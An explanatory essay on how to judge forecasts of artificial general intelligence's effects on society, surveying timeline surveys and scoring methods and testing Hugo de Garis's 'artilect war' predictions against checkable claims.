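# Can one researcher predict what artificial general intelligence will do to society?

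## What a forecast of AGI's effects on society is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. A forecast of its effects on society is a prediction of how it will change jobs, politics, health or war. Economists, company founders and practised forecasters make such predictions, and so do individual researchers, sometimes with great confidence. Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, predicted that billions will die in an "artilect war" between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. People use "AGI" to mean several different events, so readers need to know which one a forecast is about before they can judge it.

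### How the definition moves the date

One fairly exact definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy people, and forecasters with good records. It counts a commercially available system as AGI if the system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance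 by 2065.

An 80% chance times a 50% chance is 40%, so these experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%. Without the condition, the year by which they give AGI even odds is somewhere in the late 2050s. This arithmetic is rough, since the middle answers to the two questions may come from different people. Quoting 2050 without the "if" makes the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it did.

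Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he gives it a 50% chance by 2028. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. He also proposes a test in which the system must pass all the typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must search for months without finding a weak point.

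Legg's forecast and LEAP's 2050 differ by two decades, partly because they use different definitions. Legg is dating a machine as able as a typical person, while the LEAP panel is dating one that beats the top tenth of professionals in every desk job. But the forecasts also came from different people at different times, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Cases where the same crowd dated two milestones provide better evidence.

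Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The gap is strange because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains it, but they suspect the framing. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the occupation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Answers also depended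 on whether researchers had to name a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. A 50% chance of machines doing every task came 17 years out with the first form and 34 years out with the second.

Metaculus, a website where members of the public post forecasts, has a similar pair of questions. In 2026 its community's median date was September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for a "general" one, which must, among other things, pass a hard conversational test with human judges and assemble a model car. The second date had a wide range, from March 2028 to October 2036.

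Definitions explain only part of why forecasts differ, though. In late October 2025, the median date on the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was June 2033. Within about a year, forecasters had brought that date forward by more than two and a half years, although the definition had not changed. Some of the earliest dates are also for the most demanding definitions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They mean AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is more than LEAP requires. They published in November 2026, half a year after the LEAP survey and in response to new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, so the timing explains part of the difference. Demis Hassabis, who founded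 DeepMind with Legg, falls in between. He expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

Forecasts of when something like AGI will arrive range from 2027 into the next century. A predicted year means very little unless the forecaster also says how they define AGI and in which month they made the forecast.

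### What machines can do and what happens because of it

All of these dates are capability forecasts, predictions of what AI systems will be able to do. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "[t]hink feasibility, not adoption." A forecast of societal effects also needs premises about who will use the systems, what governments will allow and how the people who stand to lose will react. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on that autumn's shortening timelines, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people who discuss "timelines" often mean different things. One person may mean the time until a system has a given ability, and another the time until it has an impact in the physical world.

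LEAP's spring survey included both kinds of question. The capability question was about a measurement by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and a number METR publishes will settle the forecast. METR measures how long a software task an AI system can complete with 80% success, based on the time the task takes a skilled human. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

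The effect question was where AI will rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. In 2040 someone will have to judge whether AI has mattered as much as electricity did, and two people who agree on all the facts could still give different answers.

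Forecasts of effects can be more precise than this. Metaculus has a set of numerical questions about the world five years after AGI. Its forecasters expect a US employment-to-population ratio of about 40%, world economic growth of 7.4% a year and a 1% chance that humans are extinct. But only 28 people have forecast the employment ratio and 35 have forecast growth, compared with about 1,900 who have forecast the date of general AI on the site. Nobody can check the forecasts of effects until five years after AGI arrives, and there is no agreed date for its arrival.

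Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to measure how far people can agree about AI's capabilities and still disagree about its consequences. They described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030, through slow, moderate or rapid progress. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers asked economists how likely each level was and how fast the US economy would grow, both overall and at each level. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance. Yet their median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% a year, slightly above the official baselines, and only 3.3% in the rapid case.

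Karger and colleagues then split the total variance of the 2030 growth forecasts into parts. Economists' disagreement about growth at a given level of AI capability made up 16.1%, and their disagreement about which level AI would reach made up 0.3%. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The 0.3% is small even though the economists disagree about capability. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% chance or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more, but most expect fairly similar growth whichever scenario arrives. Karger and colleagues also concede that respondents may have pictured different machines under the same label, and that charts of past growth in the survey interface may have pulled their answers toward historical rates. Still, it seems right that someone's view of what AI will be able to do is a poor guide to what they think it will do to the economy,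 and that a correct forecast of AI's capabilities would not guarantee a correct forecast of its economic effects.

### Probabilities, calibration and base rates

Most of the forecasts above are probabilities, which are harder to mark right or wrong than flat predictions. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it also implied a 30% chance of no rain. A better test is how often it rained on all the days given a 70% chance. If it rained on about 70% of them, and the forecaster's other probabilities match in the same way, the forecaster is well calibrated.

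A useful forecaster must be well calibrated and must also distinguish the cases where an event is likely from those where it isn't. Suppose it rains on 60 days out of 200 in some town. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Over the same 200 days, a second forecaster says 90% on 50 mornings, and it rains on 45 of them. On the other 150 mornings this forecaster says 10%, and it rains on 15. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and can also tell wet days from dry ones.

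The first forecaster's 30% is a base rate, which is how often an event of some kind has happened in comparable past cases. It is the natural starting point for a forecast, and a forecaster has to improve on it to be worth listening to. The difficulty is deciding which past cases are comparable. The cases chosen are called the reference class, and a different class can give a different rate. For example, the rate of rain might be 30% across all days of the year but 50% across days in November.

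A rain forecaster can count plenty of past November days, but much of the argument about AGI is over which past events are comparable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) summarizes a survey of economists and describes the reasons they gave for expecting growth near the trend. Some pointed to electrification, automobiles and personal computers, which were in wide use for decades before productivity visibly rose. Others noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These economists class AI with big, ordinary inventions. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce scientific breakthroughs itself, which electricity never did, and on that view the old cases are a poor guide. Past data can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether those data apply to AI.

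### What "reliably" would mean for one person

People usually give one of two reasons for trusting a forecaster, either expertise in the subject or a record of accurate forecasts. A domain expert has professional knowledge of the subject, as an AI researcher does of AI. A superforecaster has proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever the subject. In the economists' study, the Forecasting Research Institute gave the superforecaster label to people who had finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who had done very well on the public site Good Judgment Open.

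Neither reason carries over automatically to AGI. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that affect AI's path. Superforecasters earned their standing mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. This result favors domain experts, at least on capability, but it is much weaker evidence about who would best forecast AGI's effects on jobs or war.

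A reasonable standard for calling one researcher's predictions of AGI's effects reliable is that, on similar questions, their probabilities match how often the events happen and their forecasts are more accurate than the base rate alone. A researcher can meet this standard and still sometimes give 30% to things that then happen. Having a record on similar questions is the demanding part. A researcher with an excellent record on what AI systems can do has shown skill at forecasting capabilities, but the economists' survey suggests that most of the disagreement about effects is about something other than capabilities.

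Evidence that a researcher can predict AGI's effects would be a list of dated predictions about society, including those that proved wrong, each with a probability and worded so that a stranger could judge whether it came true. Few people have such a record even for AI capabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) come fairly close in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They reviewed *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario they had helped write, and estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the pace it described. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%. The grade is useful because readers can adjust for the scenario's tendency to predict progress too early.

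A distinguished career in AI is weaker evidence, and so is one famous success, since some of the many people who make bold predictions will be right by luck. A researcher's confidence is not evidence until someone has checked how often their confident claims come true. If their main claim about society is that a single war will happen decades from now, no one can check it yet, unless the prediction includes smaller claims about earlier events.

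## Restating a prediction of war as claims that can be checked

De Garis has told the story of the artilect war in a book, talks and interviews, and the details vary. He has never published a list of dated predictions with probabilities. The most compact version of the story is *The Artilect War*, a 2008 AGI conference paper he wrote while directing an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China. The paper contains a long chain of smaller claims, and the dates for a few of them have passed.

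### From smaller transistors to billions of deaths

An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence. De Garis's argument that people will be able to build one starts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. He extends the trend to about 2020, when a single atom would store one bit. A handheld object contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms, so it could store 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can switch in a quadrillionth of a second, the object makes about 10³⁹ switches a second, which de Garis rounds up to 10⁴⁰. He estimates that the human brain processes 10¹⁶ bits a second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, each carrying 10 bits a second. A handheld artilect would therefore process bits 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain, and one the size of an asteroid 10³⁶ times as fast.

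De Garis conceded that the top supercomputers of 2008 processed bits at close to the brain's rate but were still far from intelligent by human standards. He thought that engineers lacked knowledge of how the brain's circuits work, and that molecule-sized robots would let neuroscientists find out. Engineers would then copy each discovery into their machines. A brain has about 10¹⁵ connections, too many for anyone to design, so they would evolve the circuits by generating random variants, testing them, keeping the best, mutating those and repeating. He predicted that household robots would get smarter every year and that brain-building would become the world's largest industry.

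The rest of the argument predicts how people will react. As robots approach human intelligence, their owners ask how smart the machines should become, and the public divides. Cosmists want to build artilects and see doing so as humanity's destiny, almost as a religion. Terrans want to prevent artilects from being built, because beings so far above humans might decide to exterminate humanity as pests. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and Terrans fear them as much as the machines. Stopping development is difficult because so much of the economy depends on the industry, and because neither the American nor the Chinese military can let the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

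The camps then form political parties, and people assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and set fire to robot factories. The Terrans realize they have to act before the machines can defeat them, so they seize the global government that de Garis expects by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists, who have followed the Terrans' arguments and armed themselves, strike back. De Garis gets a death toll in the billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon.

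### How sure de Garis is

De Garis gives no probability for any of these steps, and his wording changes within the paper. In the abstract, he says the war "will kill not millions but billions of people". When he describes how the debate starts, he says the debate "may lead to" such a war. A section later, he calls a major war "likely" in the second half of the century. He states without qualification that the Terrans will strike first, but makes the Cosmists' reply conditional. He also announces a proof that artilects will have godlike abilities, but concludes only that they could have them if someone can make them intelligent.

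De Garis expressed different degrees of confidence in other versions of the prediction. In the introduction to *The Artilect War*, a draft of his book with the same title, De Garis (2001) called the war "almost certain". In the chapter on the war, he called his ideas tentative and presented as speculation everything after the Cosmists plan their response. In an undated interview with Bruno Bayley for the website Motherboard, he predicted sabotage, assassinations and "very possibly world war".

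A reader could take these statements to mean anything from about a 50% chance of war to more than 95%. If no war happens, calling it almost certain was a much larger error than saying it may happen.

### Five things to fix in advance

Before anyone checks a prediction against the outcome, they need to settle what its words mean, how much has to happen and by what date, how probable the forecaster thinks it is, and who decides whether it came true. De Garis's claim that assassinations of "brain builder company CEOs" will start is a useful example because it already sounds specific.

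- If a brain builder is a firm that copies circuits from neuroscience, almost none of today's AI companies qualify. It is fairer to de Garis to count any company that mainly develops AI systems or robots. The killer's motive has to be opposition to smarter machines, or a bungled robbery would count.
- "Start" could mean one killing, but de Garis describes public alarm rising to the point of panic. Three killings in separate attacks seems a reasonable threshold.
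- He gives no date, only an order of events: the parties form, then the attacks begin, then the war comes. The end of 2050 would fit his timetable.
- He writes "will", which is hard to read as less than 90%. It would be better to ask him for a number.
- Courts can settle the motive when there is a trial. For the other cases, three people whom both de Garis and a critic trust could vote.

The restated question is whether opponents of more intelligent machines will have killed chief executives of AI companies in at least three separate attacks by December 31, 2050. Anyone could answer it from public records.

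Someone who wanted de Garis to be right could choose a much lower bar, such as one act of arson against any AI company. That prediction would almost certainly come true, because people have attacked new machines at least since the Luddites broke textile frames in the 1810s, so its success would be very little evidence for his theory. One sensible approach is to write down both a weak and a strong version and report the result of each. A single attack would then count as a partial hit and wouldn't be mistaken for the wave of violence he described.

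A prediction's conditions need the same care. In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that storing one bit per atom would be possible by about 2020 if Moore's law lasted that long. If the law had stopped earlier, the forecast would not have counted as wrong, because its condition would not have been met. By 2008 he had mostly dropped the condition, which made the claim easier to check.

De Garis can write a good test. Bashor (1999) reported in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* that he was planning a robot kitten with an artificial brain and would count it a success if it kept an average person amused for half an hour. The test needs only a way of choosing the average person and a firmer deadline than "a couple of years".

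### The brain for a robot kitten

The kitten was part of de Garis's earliest forecast that anyone can now check. In 1993, at the ATR research lab in Kyoto, he began saying that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Most neural networks at the time had tens or hundreds.

His plan relied on programmable chips, whose wiring an engineer can change by loading a new string of bits. If the strings could mutate and compete, circuits could evolve directly in the hardware. The engineer Michael Korkin set out to build a computer for this, the CAM-Brain Machine. It would grow and test tens of thousands of variants of a small neural circuit in about a second and store the best one in memory. Each circuit would do one job, such as detecting a movement or controlling part of a walk. Engineers would connect thousands of these circuits by hand into a brain that would control a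 life-sized robot kitten, Robokoneko, by radio.

In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a 1997 talk abstract, de Garis still expected to reach a billion neurons on time and to have the machine, the kitten and a design for a brain of 10,000 circuits by the end of that year. In December 1997 the date for the kitten moved to April 1999, according to the mailing-list post *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, then described a smaller brain of up to 40 million neurons, which ATR would build in 1999. When the first machine arrived, the Krasnow Institute, a research center in Virginia, announced in a seminar notice that work on designing the kitten's brain could now begin in earnest.

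In *An artificial brain*, De Garis and Korkin (2001) used a larger memory to raise the planned total again, to 75 million neurons in 64,000 circuits, and still expected the kitten in about two years. According to an article posted to a mailing list in 2000 under the heading *AI*, de Garis would finish the brain in 2001 and a successor with more than 10 billion neurons in about 2007. The successor would reach roughly "the level of a village idiot".

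Korkin did build the machines, and four existed by early 2001. They could evolve a circuit in seconds, but they were too buggy for proper experiments until mid-2000. De Garis's team was then evolving circuits one at a time, for tasks such as telling whether a line was moving up or down, and some circuits failed to evolve. De Garis admitted in the 2001 draft that he had no artificial brain to show.

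He also argued there that 75 million neurons was "only one order of magnitude off" his target of a billion. But 75 million was the number of neurons the machine had room for, and he did not have the working brain he had predicted. The difference was easy to miss at the time because the *Guinness Book of World Records* listed the machine as the world's largest artificial brain. A judge who had not defined "brain" in advance might well have marked the forecast as nearly right.

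Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, forwarded de Garis's account of how the project ended to a mailing list. Starlab, the Brussels laboratory where de Garis then worked, had bought a machine for half a million dollars. The building had poor air-conditioning, and the power often failed when someone switched the machine on. Starlab didn't pay the full price, so the machine's designer turned it off over the internet. The lab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine running for about a month, and by 2002 he supposed that the other machines were sitting unused.

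This is one side of a quarrel, but it is informative about forecasting. De Garis was an expert on evolving circuits, and his work on them more or less succeeded, at least for single circuits. Many of his delays occurred because a manufacturer discontinued a chip, a customer didn't pay and an employer ran out of money. A forecast about political parties, coups and wars depends on events like these at nearly every step.

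### The claims and their verdicts

De Garis also believed in 2012 that "species dominance", the question of whether humans or artilects should be on top, should be a mainstream issue by 2014, according to *Hugo de Garis on AI*, the page for a podcast interview (Danaylov, 2012). He was advising the makers of a Hollywood film on the subject, and he expected that film and Steven Spielberg's *Robopocalypse* to bring it to the public.

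The table restates de Garis's main claims so that someone could check them. Where he gave no threshold, the table uses one based on a reasonable reading of his words.

| Claim | Source | Checkable version | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion-neuron brain | de Garis, 1997 | A working artificial brain uses a billion artificial neurons | 2001 | Wrong |
| A robot kitten with an artificial brain | Bashor, 1999 | It amuses an average person for half an hour | About 2001 | Wrong |
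| The artilect issue reaches the general public | de Garis, 2001 | Debate spreads well beyond technical and academic circles | "Within only a few years" | Wrong, by his own account in 2008 |
| Species dominance becomes mainstream | Danaylov, 2012 | Major news outlets cover it as a serious issue | 2014 | Partly right |
| One bit per atom | de Garis, 2008 | A handheld device stores 10²⁴ bits | About 2020 | Wrong, though one laboratory bit worked |
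| A trillion-dollar brain-building industry | de Garis, 2001 | Yearly sales worldwide reach $1 trillion | 2021 | Wrong |
| Brain-building becomes the largest industry | de Garis, 2008 | It has higher sales than any other industry | None given | Open |
| Evolved circuits are the route to AI | de Garis, 2008 | The first AGI gets its circuits mainly by mutation and selection | When AGI arrives | Open, looks wrong |
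| The public splits into camps with parties | de Garis, 2008 | Parties founded for and against artilects hold seats in several national parliaments | None given | Open, with a partial hit on public debate |
| Assassinations begin | de Garis, 2008 | Three AI chief executives die in separate attacks | None given; 2050 suggested | Open |
| Tiny robots assemble things atom by atom | de Garis, 2001 | Such robots are in regular use | 2030 | Not due |
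| A global government exists | de Garis, 2008 | One government has authority over nearly all countries | About 2050 | Not due |
| The artilect war | de Garis, 2008 | A war over building artilects kills at least two billion people | 2100 | Not due |

Whether the forecast of one bit per atom came true depends on its wording. In 2017 IBM researchers stored a bit on a single holmium atom in a laboratory, so a forecast that this would be possible by 2020 came true. But in 2008 de Garis wrote about a handheld object with a trillion trillion bits. The largest drives on sale in 2020 held about 100 terabytes, which is less than 10¹⁵ bits and under a billionth of what such an object would hold.

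De Garis gave three different timetables for the trillion-dollar industry. In 1997 he expected it in 20 years. Around 2000, he and Korkin thought it might come within 10 years or so, and in 2001 he again put it 20 years away. By 2021, the last of these dates, no industry of the kind he described, which sold machines with evolved, brain-like circuits, was close to that size. Spending on AI of every kind has grown so fast since then that a loose enough definition would make him right a few years late. He deserves some credit for expecting an enormous market for thinking machines when many colleagues laughed at him.

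He was also right that AI would come from large networks of artificial neurons. But the leading systems of 2026 get their abilities mainly from training, in which an algorithm calculates how to adjust each connection to reduce errors. Mutation and selection play a minor role, and the systems run on conventional chips. De Garis wavered on the role of evolution. In a message Broderick passed on in 2002, he predicted that quantum computing would make evolutionary methods largely obsolete, but six years later he wrote that engineers would build artilects by evolution. As he concluded about evolved circuits, the makers of trained networks can't tell from the connections how a system will behave. This is the Terrans' argument about unpredictable complexity.

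The dates have passed for two of his claims about public debate. In 2001 he expected the issue to move from academics to the general public within a few years, but in 2008 he wrote that the debate was still largely confined to "the technocrats" and that most philosophers were unaware of it. His claim about 2014 did better. That October, Notaro (2014) remarked on all the recent talk about AI in *Transhumanism*, a reply to de Garis subtitled "No Gigadeath War". Weeks later Stephen Hawking warned that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete with self-improving machines, and the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop recalls that this made headlines. Spielberg's film, which de Garis had expected to bring the news, had not come out. Hawking was worried about machines overtaking people, whereas de Garis told Bayley that he rejects the scenario of humans against machines, because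 people will take alarm and turn on each other first.

De Garis was also working to make both of these forecasts come true. He wrote that a major aim of his book was to start the debate, and he was advising on one of the films. Someone's prediction that their own campaign will succeed is weaker evidence of foresight than a prediction about events they can't influence.

Public division is harder to judge because he has made two different predictions about it. At the end of his talks he asks the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but the result is usually between 40% and 60%, though people who attend a lecture on artilects are not a representative sample of humanity. In 2008 he argued that such an even split would make the war more bitter. But in the 2001 draft, his gut feeling was that most people would side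 with the Terrans when they had to choose, and that probably every country would adopt Terran policies. A poll in which a large majority wanted to ban superhuman AI would fit the 2001 prediction and count against the 2008 one.

De Garis's prediction has partly come true. By late 2026, arguments about whether to slow or stop AI are part of ordinary politics, which they weren't in 2008. He also made a stronger claim, that the question will dominate global politics and produce its own parties, as the question of who should own capital did in the twentieth century. That hasn't happened, and he never said when it would.

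### Critics and rival forecasts

Some critics reject the premise that machines will ever be able to take over. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, a web page of arguments against the idea, Malcolm (2000) called such predictions silly and was surprised that well-educated people took them seriously. He was writing about robot takeovers in general and doesn't mention de Garis in his summary. Even if Malcolm is right, his argument only partly answers de Garis, because the war de Garis predicts depends on enough people believing that artilects are coming, and they could fight over that belief even if it is false.

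Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, mainly offers a rival forecast. Bishop, a former colleague, describes Warwick's 1997 book *March of the Machines* as an early version of Hawking's warning. According to *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), Warwick also believes that all human beings will become cyborgs, which would leave no Terrans to start a war. De Garis calls this sort of hope naive because it would work only if everyone converted at the same rate. He thinks parents who saw a neighbor's baby turned into something alien would become more frightened, and the Terrans would attack sooner.

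Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, puts de Garis in a group of writers whose forecasts follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses: the present world is inadequate, a transformation is inevitable, and transcendent beings will inherit what comes after. He is mainly concerned with how such stories influence public debate and research funding, whether or not they are accurate. In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, he does comment on accuracy, observing that prophetic books have little record of producing apocalyptic outcomes.

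This is a choice of reference class, and de Garis prefers another. He and Korkin compare their warnings with those of the physicists of the 1930s who said that a single bomb could destroy a city. Most people thought the physicists were crazy, but Hiroshima came 12 years after Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who dismisses artilects because they sound like science fiction. It gives less support to the prediction of an artilect war, because the physicists were forecasting what a weapon could do, not who would fight whom or why.

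The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who edited a journal issue on artificial brains with de Garis, accepts much more of the argument. In *Hugo de Garis*, a profile from around 2001, he admired the CAM-Brain Machine and expected the conflict between AI's boosters and detractors to be a huge part of human dialogue over the next century. But he doubted that there would be another world war, and suspected that if one came, it would be about religion, money and national pride, with artilects mixed in at most. Goertzel and de Garis agree that people will quarrel over AI, but disagree about whether that quarrel will outweigh older ones. If people's views on AI come to predict which party they vote for better than their income, religion or nationality does, that would strengthen de Garis's case.

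De Garis's position has changed little. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026) summarizes a 90-minute interview in which he repeated his warning about the war. Current AI systems impress him so much that he treats them almost as intellectual companions. He doubts humanity can guarantee long-term control over machines that improve themselves, and he is still torn between the grandeur of artilects and their danger. In the summary, humanity "may" face an artilect war, but "may" could be the summarizer's word rather than his.

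### Why the war itself has no verdict yet

De Garis puts the war late in the century, so the prediction could come true earlier if the war breaks out, but it can't fail before 2100. In 2001 he expected to die in the 2030s, decades before that date. He gives no dates for the parties or the assassinations, so a defender can always say that those stages are still to come.

It isn't clear which war to look for, because his accounts differ. In the 2008 version, the Terrans stage a coup on Earth and purge their neighbors. In the scenario he sketched in 2001, a few hundred Cosmists go to the asteroid belt disguised as miners, build artilects in secret and threaten the Earth with tiny self-copying weapons when the Terrans find out. A war between the United States and China in which both sides used AI would match neither account, but people would still credit him with predicting it. A fair test requires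 deciding now that a war counts only if its main cause is the dispute over building artilects.

Most of the claims whose dates have passed are about technology and markets, and de Garis usually set those dates too early. A reader could reasonably expect his other hardware predictions to come true later than he said. What the missed dates imply about artilects is much less clear. He wrote in 2001 that others would succeed even if he failed to build an artificial brain, and progress in AI since then has not depended on storing one bit per atom or on building a robot kitten.

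He may even have predicted the arrival of very capable machines too late. He thought it would take many decades to work out how the brain functions, and he didn't expect computers to quickly surpass human intelligence for about 50 years. Several of the forecasters in 2026 expect AGI within a few years. If they are right, his argument that war will come is weaker, because it needs a long period in which robots become gradually more alarming while the two camps organize and arm. He acknowledged this, writing that if machines took off quickly, humanity's fate would lie with the artilects and the whole debate would become irrelevant.

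The due claims provide almost no evidence about the prediction of war. Only two of those in the table concern how society would respond to AI, and both were about publicity, which is very different from a coup or a massacre. One was wrong and the other partly right. De Garis could make his prediction easier to check by dating the stages he expects before the war. If he named a year by which an openly Terran party would hold seats in a national parliament, and gave a probability, people alive today could find out whether he was right.

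## Scoring one forecaster's record

Anyone can score a forecast that has a probability and a known outcome. The score measures how far the probability was from what happened, and the average over many forecasts summarizes a forecaster's track record. Forecasting researchers mostly use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which differ in how heavily they penalize a confident mistake.

### The price of a confident mistake

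Let p be the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a single forecast:

- Brier score = (p − o)²
- Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happened, and −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For both scores, 0 is perfect and higher numbers are worse. Suppose three people put the chance that a war will start by some date at 99%, 70% and 50%.

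| Forecast | Brier score if war starts | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if war starts | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If no war starts, the person who said 99% does twice as badly as the person who said 70% on the Brier score, and almost four times as badly on the logarithmic score. If the war does start, the extra confidence improves the Brier score by only 0.09.

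Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). If they say 99% to sound more impressive, they can expect a worse score of 0.29. A person who believes p and announces q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and the logarithmic score is proper too. A count of hits and misses isn't proper, because someone who predicts a war gets the same hit or miss whether they said 51% or 99%.

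The two scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A Brier score can't be worse than 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a single event that happens after a forecaster gave it a 0% chance makes their average infinite. That seems too harsh for a careless mistake, but the logarithmic score is more informative for rare disasters. If one person gives a catastrophic war a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.9998, which are nearly the same even though the first person thought the war 100 times as likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2.

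### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

An average Brier score combines three things: how well calibrated the forecaster is, how well they separate likely events from unlikely ones, and how hard the events were to predict. To split them up, group the forecasts by stated probability and find how often the event happened in each group. Then:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

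The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event happened in the group of forecasts with that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall base rate, so it is high when a forecaster picks out the days when the event is unusually likely or unlikely. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't change it.

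In the town where it rained on 60 of 200 days, the base rate is 0.3 and the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The table compares the two forecasters from that example with a third, who agrees with the second about which days look wet but rounds every forecast to 0 or 1.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
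| 90% on 50 days, 10% on 150 days | 0 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 100% on 50 days, 0% on 150 days | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Rounding to certainty worsens the score by only 0.01 here, and a forecaster who rounds still easily beats one who gives the base rate every day. Under the logarithmic score, the same forecaster would receive an infinite penalty.

The uncertainty term depends on the questions, so comparing the Brier scores of people who answered different ones can mislead. In a desert where it rains on 2 days out of 200, someone who says 1% every morning gets a Brier score of about 0.01 without any skill. Comparing forecasters on the same questions is fairer, as is reporting how much each one improved on the base rate. The forecaster who said 90% and 10% cut the base-rate error by 57%, from 0.21 to 0.09.

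Bad calibration sometimes shows before anyone knows the outcome. In late 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, mostly by giving a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) found that the readers' ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer falls inside more than half of them. At least half of these readers will therefore be wrong about something they were 90% sure of, even though they could have given a range as wide as 0 to 100%.

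At least half of the readers would be wrong on this question whatever happened, so their errors can't be explained by a surprise that would have caught well-calibrated people too. Carlini saw the same overconfidence throughout the survey. Some readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI labs would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, and OpenAI reached the top of that range within a year. Readers gave more sensible ranges on a question about catastrophes caused by AI, where nearly everyone who allowed for a million deaths or a trillion dollars of damage also allowed for none.

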